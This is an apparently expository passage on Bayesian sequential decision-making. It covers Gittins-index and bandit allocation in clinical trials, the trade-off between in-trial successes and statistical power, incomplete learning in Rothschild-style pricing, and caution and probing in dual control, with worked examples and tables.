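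At c = 0.52, for example, trying the new treatment first raises the expected number of successes from 1.04 to 1.093. The first patient's chance of success falls from 0.52 to 0.50, while the second patient's rises from 0.52 to about 0.593. This is an improvement when both patients are given equal weight, even though it makes the first patient worse off for the second patient's benefit.

With three patients the threshold is 13/22, or about 0.591. Villar and colleagues calculated thresholds of 0.811 with 40 patients left and 0.856 with 80. A doctor with 80 patients left and a uniform belief should therefore try the new treatment even if the standard one works 85 per cent of the time. If the new treatment disappoints, the doctor soon drops it, and if it works 95 per cent of the time, nearly all the remaining patients benefit. The uniform belief assigns a probability of 0.15 to the new treatment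 working more than 85 per cent of the time. A doctor who has seen many new drugs fail to beat a good standard treatment would be less hopeful and have a lower threshold.

### The Gittins index

These thresholds measure how attractive an uncertain treatment is by comparing it with one whose success rate is known. The *Gittins index* is the same threshold for a process that never ends, in which each patient counts γ times as much as the one before. It is the known success rate c at which a doctor is indifferent between giving everyone the standard treatment and trying the uncertain one now, with the option to abandon it later.

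To compute the index, write m = a/(a + b) for the mean and V(a, b) for the best discounted total when these two treatments are available. Then

V(a, b) = max( c/(1 − γ), m + γ[ m V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) V(a, b + 1) ] ).

The first term is the value of switching to the standard treatment. The switch is permanent because the doctor learns nothing about the other treatment while using the standard one. The index is the c at which the two terms are equal.

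Each rule for when to stop using the uncertain treatment gives a ratio, the expected discounted number of successes before stopping divided by the expected discounted number of patients treated before stopping. An equivalent definition of the index is the highest such ratio. In the two-patient problem, the doctor stops after a failure, so the ratio is (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 1/2), which is again 5/9.

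The index used to be considered hard to compute. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it by guessing c, solving the equation backwards from a distant cut-off, and raising or lowering the guess depending on which term is larger. His program found the indices for 5,151 pairs of counts in just over four minutes.

The table gives some of the values that Villar and colleagues calculated, starting from a uniform belief. The last column holds Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.99.

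| Results so far | 1 patient left | 40 left | 80 left | No end, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5000 | 0.8107 | 0.8558 | 0.8699 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.5000 | 0.7239 | 0.7689 | 0.7844 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.5000 | 0.6447 | 0.6812 | 0.6952 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.5000 | 0.6075 | 0.6380 | 0.6504 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.4000 | 0.6067 | 0.6552 | 0.6726 |

With one patient left, the index equals the mean. An untested treatment has a Gittins index of 0.8699 and a mean of 0.5. Gittins and Wang call the difference, here 0.3699, the *learning component*. This component is a rate per patient, whereas the information term for the untested option was a total over the remaining rounds.

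The learning component shrinks as results accumulate. A treatment with one success and one failure has the same mean as one with three of each, 1/2, but its index is higher, 0.7844 against 0.6952. A treatment with one success and two failures ranks above one with five of each, although its mean is only 0.4. With 40 patients left, the treatment with five of each ranks very slightly higher, because fewer patients remain to benefit from a discovery.

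### Scoring each treatment separately

The *index theorem* states that always giving the next patient the treatment with the highest Gittins index attains the Bayes-optimal value. In a trial, the theorem requires an endless sequence of patients and a constant discount factor. Each patient gets one treatment, and the doctor sees the result before treating the next patient. Results for one treatment must give no information about another, so that the belief about a treatment changes only when a patient receives it.

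*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) presents Richard Weber's interpretation of the index as a price, which leads to a short proof. Suppose that a supplier charges the hospital a fee, measured in successes, each time it uses a treatment. The hospital can stop at any time, and the index is the highest fee at which it would start. If bad results push the index below the fee, the supplier cuts the fee to the new index, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

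At these fees, the hospital cannot expect a profit under any policy, so its expected discounted successes never exceed the discounted fees it expects to pay. Each treatment's fee can only fall, and how it falls depends on that treatment's own results, not on when the hospital uses it. Because earlier payments count for more, the discounted total is largest if the hospital always uses the treatment with the highest current fee. Choosing the highest index does this, and it also lets the hospital break even, because the hospital never drops a treatment whose index is above its fee. The hospital's expected discounted successes therefore equal the largest expected discounted total of fees that any policy could pay, so no policy can do better.

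This turns a problem with many treatments into separate problems with one uncertain treatment each. According to the formulas of Villar and colleagues, the recursion for three treatments and 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations, while the index method takes 4,851 for each guess at c, however many treatments there are. The doctor can also add a new treatment halfway through without recalculating the others.

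The fee argument fails if an unused treatment's index can change. If two treatments are doses of the same drug, a success with one suggests that the other may work too. In a trial with a fixed end, an unused treatment's index falls with each patient, because fewer patients remain to benefit from what the doctor learns about it. Lattimore notes that the index rule is therefore not always Bayes-optimal with a fixed horizon, although it is when only one of two treatments is uncertain. The columns for 40 and 80 patients contain finite-horizon indices, also called Whittle indices. Choosing by these indices closely approximates the Bayes-optimal rule when several treatments are uncertain.

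Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, prove a version of the theorem that also covers some undiscounted problems. In one of their examples, an agent has a prize worth 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes before keeping a single prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. An agent looking only one step ahead would open the first box, which has an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for the second. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so an agent following them opens the second. Starting there is better, worth 11.4 in total against 11.3, since the agent can still open the first box if the second is empty. Scully and Terenin recommend comparing uncertain options with equivalent certain ones even where the theorem fails, because the resulting policies often perform well.

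### A simulated trial

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients with a standard treatment that works 30 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50 per cent of the time. The allocation rules started from uniform priors and did not use these rates. The researchers simulated the trial 10,000 times under each rule.

Equal randomisation gave each patient the same chance of either treatment. The myopic rule gave each patient the treatment with the higher mean. The Gittins rule used a discount factor of 0.99.

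*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws a success rate for each treatment from the current belief and gives the patient the treatment with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each treatment with the probability that that treatment is the best under the current belief. The method explores without planning ahead, and its choices do not depend on how many patients remain. Suppose the last patient can have either a standard treatment with a known success rate of 0.52 or an untested one with a uniform belief over its success rate. Thompson sampling picks the untested treatment with probability 0.48, although its expected success rate is lower, at 0.5, and nobody will use the result.

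The simulation used a more cautious version, which raises the selection probabilities to a power and rescales them. The power grows from almost 0 at the start to 1/2 at the end. Even for the last patient, a treatment with a 90 per cent probability of being better has only a 75 per cent chance of selection. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* describes this tuned version as the usual one in biostatistics, while machine-learning researchers mostly use the original.

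The *power* in the last column below is the probability that the final statistical test detects the new treatment's advantage. Villar and colleagues chose a trial size of 148 patients so that equal randomisation would reach a power of at least 0.8, with about a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if the treatments were equally good.

| Allocation rule | Average successes | Share of patients on the better treatment | Power |
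|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.17 | 50% | 0.809 |
| Thompson sampling (tuned) | 64.85 | 69% | 0.795 |
| Myopic rule | 67.75 | 78% | 0.228 |
| Gittins rule | 70.21 | 86% | 0.364 |
| Finite-horizon index | 70.73 | 88% | 0.282 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 74 | 100% | – |

The Gittins rule produced 11 more successes than equal randomisation and came within 4 successes of the ceiling. The myopic rule also did well on average, but its number of successes varied about twice as much from trial to trial as that of equal randomisation. It stopped using the better treatment in 17 per cent of trials, compared with 0.35 per cent for the Gittins rule.

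These figures measure performance only for true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and the best rule for this pair is not necessarily Bayes-optimal under the uniform beliefs.

### Why the results are rarely conclusive

A test of the difference between two treatments needs enough patients on both. The Gittins rule gave the standard treatment to 19 patients on average and the new one to 129. The true difference of 0.2 is about 2.5 standard errors with 74 patients in each group, but only about 1.75 with 19 and 129. Group sizes fixed in advance at 19 and 129 would give a power of roughly 0.54, so the imbalance explains much of the loss of power but not all. Villar and colleagues attribute the loss to each allocation's dependence on earlier results, which is most severe when a rule shifts patients permanently as soon as one treatment has better results.

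The same dependence distorts the estimates. Under the Gittins rule, the observed success rate of the standard treatment averaged 0.23 across the simulated trials, although the true rate was 0.3. If a treatment has a run of bad luck, the doctor stops using it, so its observed rate stays low. The new treatment's observed rate stayed close to 0.5, so its advantage looked larger than it was.

The doctor doesn't need to correct the Bayesian belief for how patients were allocated, because the allocation rule cancels out of Bayes' rule. A regulator who wants a guaranteed error rate whatever the true success rates are has to account for the allocation rule.

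The low power follows from the objective, which counts successes among the patients in the trial and gives no credit for a conclusive test. The doctor needs less evidence to choose well than to convince someone else at the 5 per cent level. The Gittins rule abandoned the better treatment in only about 1 trial in 290, yet the test failed to detect that treatment's advantage in nearly two trials out of three. By a rough calculation, picking the treatment with more successes after an equally randomised trial of this size would be wrong in about 1 trial in 180. The equal trial therefore has no clear advantage for choosing a treatment, but it is more likely to show a difference at the 5 per cent level.

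### Patients outside the trial

One reply is that the objective includes too few people. If the trial's result affects thousands of later patients, information is worth more, and a Bayes-optimal policy should collect more of it. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, criticize most adaptive methods for allocating patients based only on past results, regardless of how many patients are still to come. In the Gittins index, the discount factor can represent that number, and the learning component grows as the factor approaches 1.

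How much this changes the trial depends on how later doctors use the evidence. If they choose the treatment that is better under the final belief, the Gittins rule already serves them well in this example. If they adopt the new treatment only after a statistically significant result, a trial without one lowers each later patient's chance of success by 0.2.

In the simulations, that adoption rule leads to adoption in 80.9 per cent of trials with equal randomisation and 36.4 per cent with the Gittins rule, so the expected number of successes per later patient is 0.445 × 0.2 = 0.089 higher after equal randomisation. The Gittins rule produces 11 more successes during the trial, but about 124 later patients cancel that gain. The tuned Thompson sampling produces more total successes than the Gittins rule beyond about 62 later patients, and equal randomisation produces more than Thompson sampling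 only beyond about 2,000. This last figure is very uncertain, because the two methods differ in power by just 1.4 percentage points and Thompson sampling had a slightly higher rate of false positives. All three thresholds are rough and apply only to success rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

The reply is therefore right for common diseases if doctors wait for statistical proof. A designer could include those later patients in the utility function and look for the Bayes-optimal policy for everyone. The index theorem would no longer apply, because the final reward would depend on the results of both treatments together. The recursion would still be manageable for two treatments and 148 patients, at about 19 million calculations.

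A trial for a rare disease may include a large share of everyone who has it. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 80 patients and four treatments with success rates from 0.3 to 0.6. Equal randomisation produced 36 successes with a power of only 0.30, so even this design was unlikely to give a conclusive answer. The Gittins rule produced 41.6 successes, with a power close to zero. The finite-horizon index, which accounts for the trial's short length, did better than the Gittins rule on both measures, with 42.7 successes and a power of 0.10.

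Don Berry, a leading advocate of Bayesian trials, has remarked that the goal of treating patients effectively "in the trial as well as out" is itself controversial. A critic who thinks a trial exists only to inform later treatment rejects the utility function, so a better calculation can't resolve the disagreement.

With more than two treatments, the conflict between successes and power is weaker. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 423 patients, a control and three new treatments, only one of which was better than the control. They reserved one patient in four for the control and allocated the rest by the Gittins rule. This *controlled Gittins* design produced 182 successes with a power of 0.925, against 148 and 0.814 for equal randomisation. Equal randomisation assigns half the patients to new treatments that are no better than the control. The controlled design moves most of these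 patients to the best treatment, which helps both the patients and the final comparison. The unmodified Gittins rule produced 198 successes, but with a power of 0.428.

### Regret as a rival objective

Much of the bandit literature aims for low regret instead of a high Bayes-optimal value. In the two-treatment simulation, the ceiling was 74 successes, so regret was about 3.8 for the Gittins rule and 14.8 for equal randomisation. The two objectives agree if regret is averaged over the belief, because the average ceiling is the known-environment bound, which is the same for every policy.

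Maximizing expected discounted successes can conflict with keeping regret low for every possible set of success rates. Villar and colleagues describe a minimal requirement for low regret, that the regret per patient should approach zero as the number of patients grows, whatever the rates. A policy can meet this requirement only if it keeps trying every treatment. The Gittins rule with a fixed discount factor does not do this, and it may permanently abandon the better treatment. A Bayes-optimal doctor accepts that risk because the patients who would benefit from more tests come too late to carry much weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the patient 750 places later has less than one thousandth of the current patient's weight.

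The *upper confidence bound* rule (UCB) is the best-known method designed for low regret. It adds a bonus to each treatment's observed success rate. The bonus shrinks as more patients receive the treatment and grows slowly while they receive others, so the doctor eventually returns to every treatment. In the simulation with 148 patients, UCB produced 66.0 successes with a power of 0.799, both slightly higher than with the tuned Thompson sampling.

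Lattimore showed that the conflict depends heavily on the discounting. He studied options with normally distributed rewards, a fixed horizon of n rounds and no discounting. Let Δ be how far an option's average reward falls below the best option's. He proved that a finite-horizon index rule starting from a flat belief has regret of at most a constant times the sum of (log n)/Δ + Δ over the inferior options. Apart from the constant, no method that works reasonably well for all possible averages can have regret that grows more slowly. He proved the same guarantee for the exact Bayes-optimal policy when there are two options.

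A Bayes-optimal agent with a long horizon can therefore have low regret in each environment, even though it optimizes only the average across environments. With a fixed discount factor, its regret can fail to be low in some environments, because discounting acts like a deadline.

### Use in real trials

Clinical trials were the chief practical motivation for the theory. In 1985 the statistician Peter Armitage suggested that either the theorists had the wrong problem or the people running trials were culpably unaware of the theory, or both. Thirty years later, Villar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied a bandit model to an actual trial. Smith and Villar repeated this in 2017, and *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* reported in 2021 that its authors still knew of no such trial. There still seems to be no trial that allocates patients by the Gittins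 index, although the latest explicit statement dates from 2021.

In *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) found 65 trials, planned between 1985 and 2023, that were designed to shift patients towards promising treatments. Of these, 83 per cent used a Bayesian allocation algorithm. Designers usually restricted the algorithm. In 88 per cent of the trials, adaptation began only after an initial period, and 51 per cent limited how far the allocation could move. Among the trials with available results, none had given too many patients an ineffective treatment.

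The first of the 65, in 1985, tested a form of life support for newborns with respiratory failure. It used a simple adaptive rule and ended with an extreme imbalance between the groups. *Some performance considerations* names the controversy over how to interpret this trial as one reason so few adaptive trials followed. The next one Wilson and colleagues found was from 2003.

Delayed results are a serious practical obstacle to using the Gittins rule, which requires each patient's result before the next patient can start. In the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, the median time to observe an outcome was 56 days. At that pace, treating 148 patients one after another would take almost 23 years. Smith and Villar suggest updating after batches of patients instead, though this is no longer exactly optimal.

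Another problem is the lack of randomisation, which a Bayes-optimal policy never needs. In a real trial, a doctor who can predict the next treatment may influence which patient gets it, and the health of new recruits may change over the years. Random allocation protects against both. The Beta model assigns no probability to these possibilities, so its optimal policy does not guard against them.

The protocol of *StratosPHere 2*, a trial of two drugs and a placebo for a rare form of high blood pressure in the lungs, is a compromise. The investigators start from the same uniform Beta beliefs and update the allocation probabilities as results arrive. They still assign patients at random and guarantee a minimum number for the placebo group. They keep the exact settings secret until the trial ends so that nobody can predict the next allocation.

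Even these less ambitious designs remain uncommon. *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials* (Das, Deliu and colleagues, 2025) points to practical difficulties such as missing data and small groups in which the actual allocation differs from the intended probabilities. The statistical theory also has gaps. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies of how to analyse adaptive trials. Where the measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated the power of their tests, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of their estimates.

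## A seller who settles on the wrong price

A doctor who follows the Gittins rule may abandon the better treatment for good. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found the same outcome for a seller who maximises expected discounted profit without knowing how many customers will buy at each price. A seller who follows the best policy under their belief can, with positive probability, charge the worse price for ever. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

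### Rothschild's shop

Customers arrive one at a time. The seller posts one of a small number of prices, and each customer either buys or leaves. Each price has its own constant probability of a sale, which the seller does not know. A higher price earns more per sale but may bring fewer sales. If the seller's beliefs about the prices are independent, the prices are like treatments in a trial, and the Gittins index rule attains the Bayes-optimal value.

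Suppose a seller can charge one of two prices. At the low price, every customer buys and the seller earns 0.5 from each. At the high price, the seller earns 1 per sale but has a uniform belief about the share of customers who will buy. With a discount factor of 0.99, charging the low price forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

The table shows what happens if the seller tries the high price and one customer after another leaves without buying. The indices come from Villar and colleagues' table, and the other columns follow from the Beta belief.

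| Customers lost in a row | Index of the high price | Expected cost of one more test | Probability that the high price is better | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8699 | 0 | 1/2 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.7005 | 0.167 | 1/4 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 0.5671 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.4701 | 0.3 | 1/16 | 0.625 |

After three failures the index is below 0.5, so the seller switches to the low price. Sales at the low price provide no information about the high one, so the seller's belief about the high price doesn't change and the seller keeps charging the low price.

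If 60 per cent of customers would in fact buy at the high price, it earns 0.6 per customer and the seller was wrong to abandon it. The probability of three failures in a row is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The seller also abandons the high price after one sale and five failures, which bring the index down to 0.4509. This can happen in three orders without the seller having stopped earlier, which raises the total probability to about 0.082, and longer sequences add more. Identical shops that start with the same belief can therefore end up charging different prices.

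### Why the seller does not test again

After three failures, the seller expects 20 per cent of customers to buy at the high price, so one more test costs 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in expected profit. Knowing for certain which price is better would be worth 0.625, but one customer's response is far less informative. Two more tests would cost nearly 0.6.

The index also accounts for longer testing plans. Even the best plan earns a discounted average of only 0.4701 per customer while testing lasts, compared with 0.5 at the low price. Testing again would therefore lower the seller's expected earnings, even though there is a 1 in 16 chance that the high price is better.

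A seller can settle on the wrong price even when the seller's belief is correct. Among 64 shops whose true shares really do follow a uniform distribution, an average of 16 lose their first three customers at the high price, and in one of those 16 the high price is the better one. The owner of that shop has seen the same results as the other 15 owners. A rule that made all 16 keep trying the high price would help one shop at the expense of the others, and the expected gain would not cover the cost.

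A more patient seller tests for longer, because the answer is useful for more customers. With a discount factor of 0.999, certainty is worth ten times as much as in the table. But each further failure more than halves that value, while the cost of a test rises towards 0.5. After seven failures in a row, certainty would be worth 0.217 and the next test would cost 0.389, so the seller must have stopped by then. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the limit is ten failures. If the true share is 0.6, the probability of seven failures in a row is about 0.0016, and of ten about 0.0001. A more patient seller is therefore less likely to settle on the wrong price, but with these two prices the error remains possible at any discount factor below 1.

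### Where beliefs end up

Later economists asked how general Rothschild's result was. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied an agent who discounts future rewards over an infinite horizon and may give up immediate reward for information. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some problems. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien extended the analysis in 1991, again for fairly general sets of actions. In *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) showed that for linear processes the agent's actions also converge.

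Beliefs converge because the expected belief after an update equals the current belief. Let q be the agent's current probability for one of two hypotheses. Since this probability has zero expected change and must stay between 0 and 1, the expected squares of all its future changes add up to at most q(1 − q). The changes must therefore shrink to zero under any policy, even a very bad one.

An agent's beliefs can stop changing because it has learned the truth, or because it has settled on an action whose results would be equally likely under all the remaining hypotheses. Charging the low price in Rothschild's shop is such an action. Every customer buys at that price whatever the demand at the high one, so the seller learns nothing about that demand however long it keeps charging the low price. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, call data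 of this sort *endogenous*, because the agent's own choices determine which data it gets.

If every price the seller charges is informative, however, the seller learns the true demand curve without trying to. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analysed a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. They showed that if the curves differ by at least some fixed amount at every price the seller charges, the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast.

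### When any price is possible

Rothschild's seller could choose from only a few prices, so every test had a substantial cost. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) lists this among the reasons why a rational agent may stop experimenting. A seller who can charge any price could test demand with a very small price change, which costs almost nothing. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed that even this seller may never learn the truth when following the optimal policy.

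Harrison and colleagues give an example with two straight demand curves. At price p, the probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both curves, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's response about which curve is true.

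A myopic seller considers only the next customer. Let q be the probability the seller assigns to the second curve. At q = 2/3 the myopic price is 1, so the seller learns nothing and charges 1 again. A seller who starts with a different q can still end up at 2/3. As q approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1, customers' responses become less informative, and q moves in smaller steps. Harrison and colleagues proved that in the linear case q can never jump across 2/3.

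Starting from q = 1/2, the belief can end only at 0 or at 2/3, where the seller gets stuck. Its average final value must equal its starting value, so the probability of ending at 2/3 is 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 3/4. The seller always gets stuck if the second curve is true, and gets stuck half the time if the first is true. A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, which is 8 per cent less than the best price would earn under the first curve and 6 per cent less under the second.

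A Bayes-optimal seller would leave this trap if enough customers were still to come. Suppose the belief is exactly 2/3 and the seller charges 1 + ε instead of 1, where ε is small. Since 1 is the best price for the next customer, this costs only 0.5ε². The customer's response then moves the belief by about 0.27ε in one direction or the other, which lets the seller choose slightly better prices afterwards and gain about 0.0128ε² per later customer. Both amounts are proportional to ε², so making the test smaller does not change which is larger. The total gain exceeds the cost after about 39 later customers, or with a discount factor above about 0.975.

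In this example, a seller more patient than that cannot get stuck at any belief. Loertscher and McLennan note that an uninformative action can be optimal only where it also maximizes the immediate reward, which here happens only at q = 2/3. McLennan's result concerns sellers who care about the future, but not very much. Patience can therefore prevent incomplete learning here, whereas in Rothschild's shop it only makes incomplete learning less likely.

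Loertscher and McLennan extended the result to any number of hypotheses. They also showed that the seller's belief may converge to the critical point even if it is free to pass it. Near that point the seller's actions reveal little, so an observation can hardly move the belief much further away, but it may bring the belief much closer. Under their conditions the logarithm of the distance to the critical point falls on average, and with positive probability the distance shrinks to zero. They proved that the optimal policy can have this property if the discount factor is positive and small enough.

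The shape of demand also matters. In a second example, Harrison and colleagues use two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. As q rises past 0.54, the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 because expected profit has two peaks. The seller therefore never charges 0.95 and soon learns which curve is true without trying to experiment.

### Must a good learner find the best price?

Someone may object that an agent with unlimited time, a sensible initial belief and a correct method of updating it should eventually find the best option. If the agent settles on the wrong price forever, its objective looks defective.

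The objection assumes a different objective, finding the best price in the long run, which places no limit on how much the seller loses first. A seller could meet that objective by choosing prices at random for the first million customers and only then starting to learn. Discounted expected profit has the opposite weakness, since it gives little weight to later customers. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the customers after the thousandth together count for less than 1/200 as much as the first.

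Suppose a seller follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a thousand customers, then tests the high price again at ever longer intervals and otherwise charges whichever price has the better record. Because the tests never end, with probability 1 this seller eventually settles on the better price outside the tests. Compared with following the Bayes-optimal policy throughout, expected discounted profit changes by less than 0.005, out of a total above 50. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved more generally that for any positive loss, however small, some policy within that loss of the optimum learns every parameter that the data can identify. Other policies equally close to the optimum behave very differently in the limit.

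An agent can therefore eventually discover the truth while giving up almost no reward, but discovering it early means giving up more. Villar and colleagues simulated a version of the Gittins rule that adds a random bonus to each treatment's index. The bonus shrinks as results accumulate but never disappears, so the doctor never abandons a treatment completely. In the simulated trial with 148 patients, this rule produced 65.5 successes on average, about 5 fewer than the ordinary Gittins rule, but it more than doubled the power, to 0.785.

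Whether incomplete learning is a defect depends on what the discount factor represents. A discount factor of 0.99 may represent a 1 per cent chance that the shop will close after each customer. In that case, a seller who wrongly drops the high price makes that mistake only until the shop closes, serving another 100 customers on average and losing about 10 in total. If the shop will stay open and its owner cares about customers in the distant future, 0.99 doesn't match the owner's preferences, and the remedy is to change it.

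The two objectives also become closer as the seller becomes more patient. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) cites index rules by Lai and by Chang and Lai that are asymptotically optimal as the discount factor approaches 1, both on average over the belief and for each possible set of true values.

### Pricing methods that keep testing

Harrison and colleagues had in mind sellers of consumer credit, who quote prices to one customer after another. Such companies commonly estimate demand with Bayesian methods, choose the best price for the current estimates, and repeat as data arrive. They choose each price without considering that they will estimate demand again, so they learn only by accident.

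In simulations of the example with straight demand curves, Harrison and colleagues measured regret in units of the expected profit that a seller who knew the true curve would earn from one customer. Starting from q = 1/2, the myopic seller lost 14.5 units over 250 customers and 27.4 over 500, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

Either of two simple changes stops the loss from growing. The first is to avoid prices too close to 1. With a minimum distance of 0.2, the loss levelled off at about 7 units. The second is to charge a fixed test price whenever q comes close to 2/3. With the best settings, this reduced the loss over 2,000 customers to 4.1 units. Harrison and colleagues concluded that looking for the exactly optimal policy "appears pointless for all practical purposes".

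That conclusion is convincing for their example, where no policy could save more than about four customers' worth of profit, but it depends on favourable conditions. The seller knows that one of two curves is true and where they cross, and the settings were the best of those tried on this same example. A test price of 0.83, used only when q was within 0.05 of 2/3, lost 26.8 units. Harrison and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend the minimum-distance rule to more general beliefs.

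A customer who expects to return may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, hoping the seller will charge less next time. A refusal therefore no longer shows that the price was too high for that customer. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller then often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful. The seller may even start with a price below the lowest value the buyer could place on the product, so that the buyer has no reason to refuse as a signal.

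Changes in demand may help a seller learn. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* examines a decision maker who treats the latest estimate of an unknown parameter as if it were the truth. If the parameter is constant, the estimate can converge to a wrong value at which the chosen action reveals nothing. If the true value drifts away from that point at a critical rate, the decision maker may avoid getting stuck there, because the results stop agreeing with the wrong estimate.

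## Steering a system whose response is unknown

Control engineers studied a version of the seller's problem more than a decade before Rothschild did. Suppose a helmsman takes over an unfamiliar ship. Each turn of the wheel changes the ship's heading and shows how strongly the ship responds. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the term *dual control* for such problems, in which the controller acts both to direct the system towards its target and to learn about it so that later actions can be better.

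In *Dual control theory. II* (1960), Feldbaum derived the optimal rule in general form. He used dynamic programming, the same backward recursion over belief states as before, which in principle gives the best combination of directing and investigating. His *Theory of dual control* (1961) worked through two cases: keeping a linear system steady with the least mean-square error, and searching automatically for the lowest point of a parabola.

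### One unknown number

In the simplest case, a system has a position x, and the controller wants to keep it at zero. An input u moves it to

x′ = x + bu + e,

where e is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The number b, called the *gain*, is constant but unknown, and the controller's belief about it is normal with mean m and variance P. Each step costs x′², and the input itself is free. Since the objective is now a cost, the Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected total.

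After each step the controller sees x′, so it knows bu + e, which is a noisy measurement of the gain. By Bayes' rule, the belief stays normal, with

1/P′ = 1/P + u²/σ²,
m′ = m + (x′ − x − mu) × Pu/(σ² + Pu²).

An input of zero gives no information about b, and doubling the input quadruples the information. The controller can calculate the new variance before it acts, but not the new mean.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove that an update does not change the expected value of m² + P, the squared mean plus the variance of the gain estimate, whatever the input. On average, learning only moves part of this total from the variance to the squared mean. This is useful because the controller can exploit a gain it knows to be strong, whether positive or negative.

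### Three controllers

The expected cost of the next step is

(x + mu)² + Pu² + σ².

A *certainty-equivalence* controller treats m as the true gain. It ignores the middle term and chooses u = −x/m, which would bring the system to zero, apart from noise, if m were correct.

A *cautious* controller minimises the whole expression. Setting its derivative to zero gives

u = −mx/(m² + P),

with an expected cost of σ² + x²P/(m² + P). The uncertainty P shrinks the input, because an error in the gain does more damage when the input is large.

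The optimal controller also counts how the input changes the later belief. With one step left, that belief has no further use, so the cautious rule is optimal. With two steps left, the optimal controller chooses the u that minimises

(x + mu)² + Pu² + σ² + E[ σ² + x′²P′/(m′² + P′) ],

where E is the expectation over the position and belief that will follow. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separated two effects of uncertainty on the best input. *Caution* favours small inputs, which limit the damage from an error in the gain. *Probing* favours large ones, which make later estimates more accurate.

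The table compares the controllers over two steps, starting at x = 3, with m = 0.5, P = 1 and σ² = 1. The row for no first input assumes the best possible second input.

| First input chosen by | First input | Expected cost of the first step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −6 | 37 | infinite |
| Nobody (no first input) | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Cautious controller | −1.2 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
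| Optimal controller | −1.8 | 8.65 | 13.8 |

The certainty-equivalence controller does far worse than leaving the system alone. It divides by its estimate of the gain, and the second estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes its expected total loss infinite. The optimal controller has a slightly higher expected loss than the cautious one in the first step, but a larger reduction in the second step gives it a lower total.

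### When the input is as likely to help as to harm

Now let the belief have mean 0, with everything else unchanged. The direction in which an input will push the system is then unknown. Certainty equivalence treats the gain as 0, so no input appears to have any effect and the controller uses u = 0, as does the cautious controller. Neither learns anything in the first step, so both use u = 0 again in the second. For each controller, the expected costs of the two steps are 9 + 1 = 10 and 9 + 2 = 11, a total of 21.

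Suppose the controller instead starts with an input of 1. The expected cost of the first step rises to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Let z be the observed movement, so that x′ = 3 + z. Before the step, z has mean 0 and variance 2, one unit from the gain and one from the noise. After observing z, the controller's belief about the gain has mean z/2 and variance 1/2. If the system moves by +2, for example, it is at 5 and the gain is probably positive. The best second input is then −3.33, with an expected cost of 9.33, compared with 26 for doing nothing.

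To average over all possible movements, write z = √2 t, where t is a standard normal variable. The expected cost of the second step is

1 + E[ (3 + √2 t)²/(1 + t²) ] = 1 + 9 × 0.656 + 2 × 0.344 = 7.59.

The average of 1/(1 + t²) is 0.656, and the average of t²/(1 + t²) is 0.344. The term proportional to t in the expanded square averages to zero. The total is 11 + 7.59 = 18.59, which is 2.41 less than with no input.

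The same calculation for other first inputs gives:

| First input | Cost of the first step | Cost of the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 9.37 | 19.62 |
| 1 | 11 | 7.59 | 18.59 |
| 1.2 | 11.44 | 7.06 | 18.50 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.65 | 19.65 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.69 | 23.69 |

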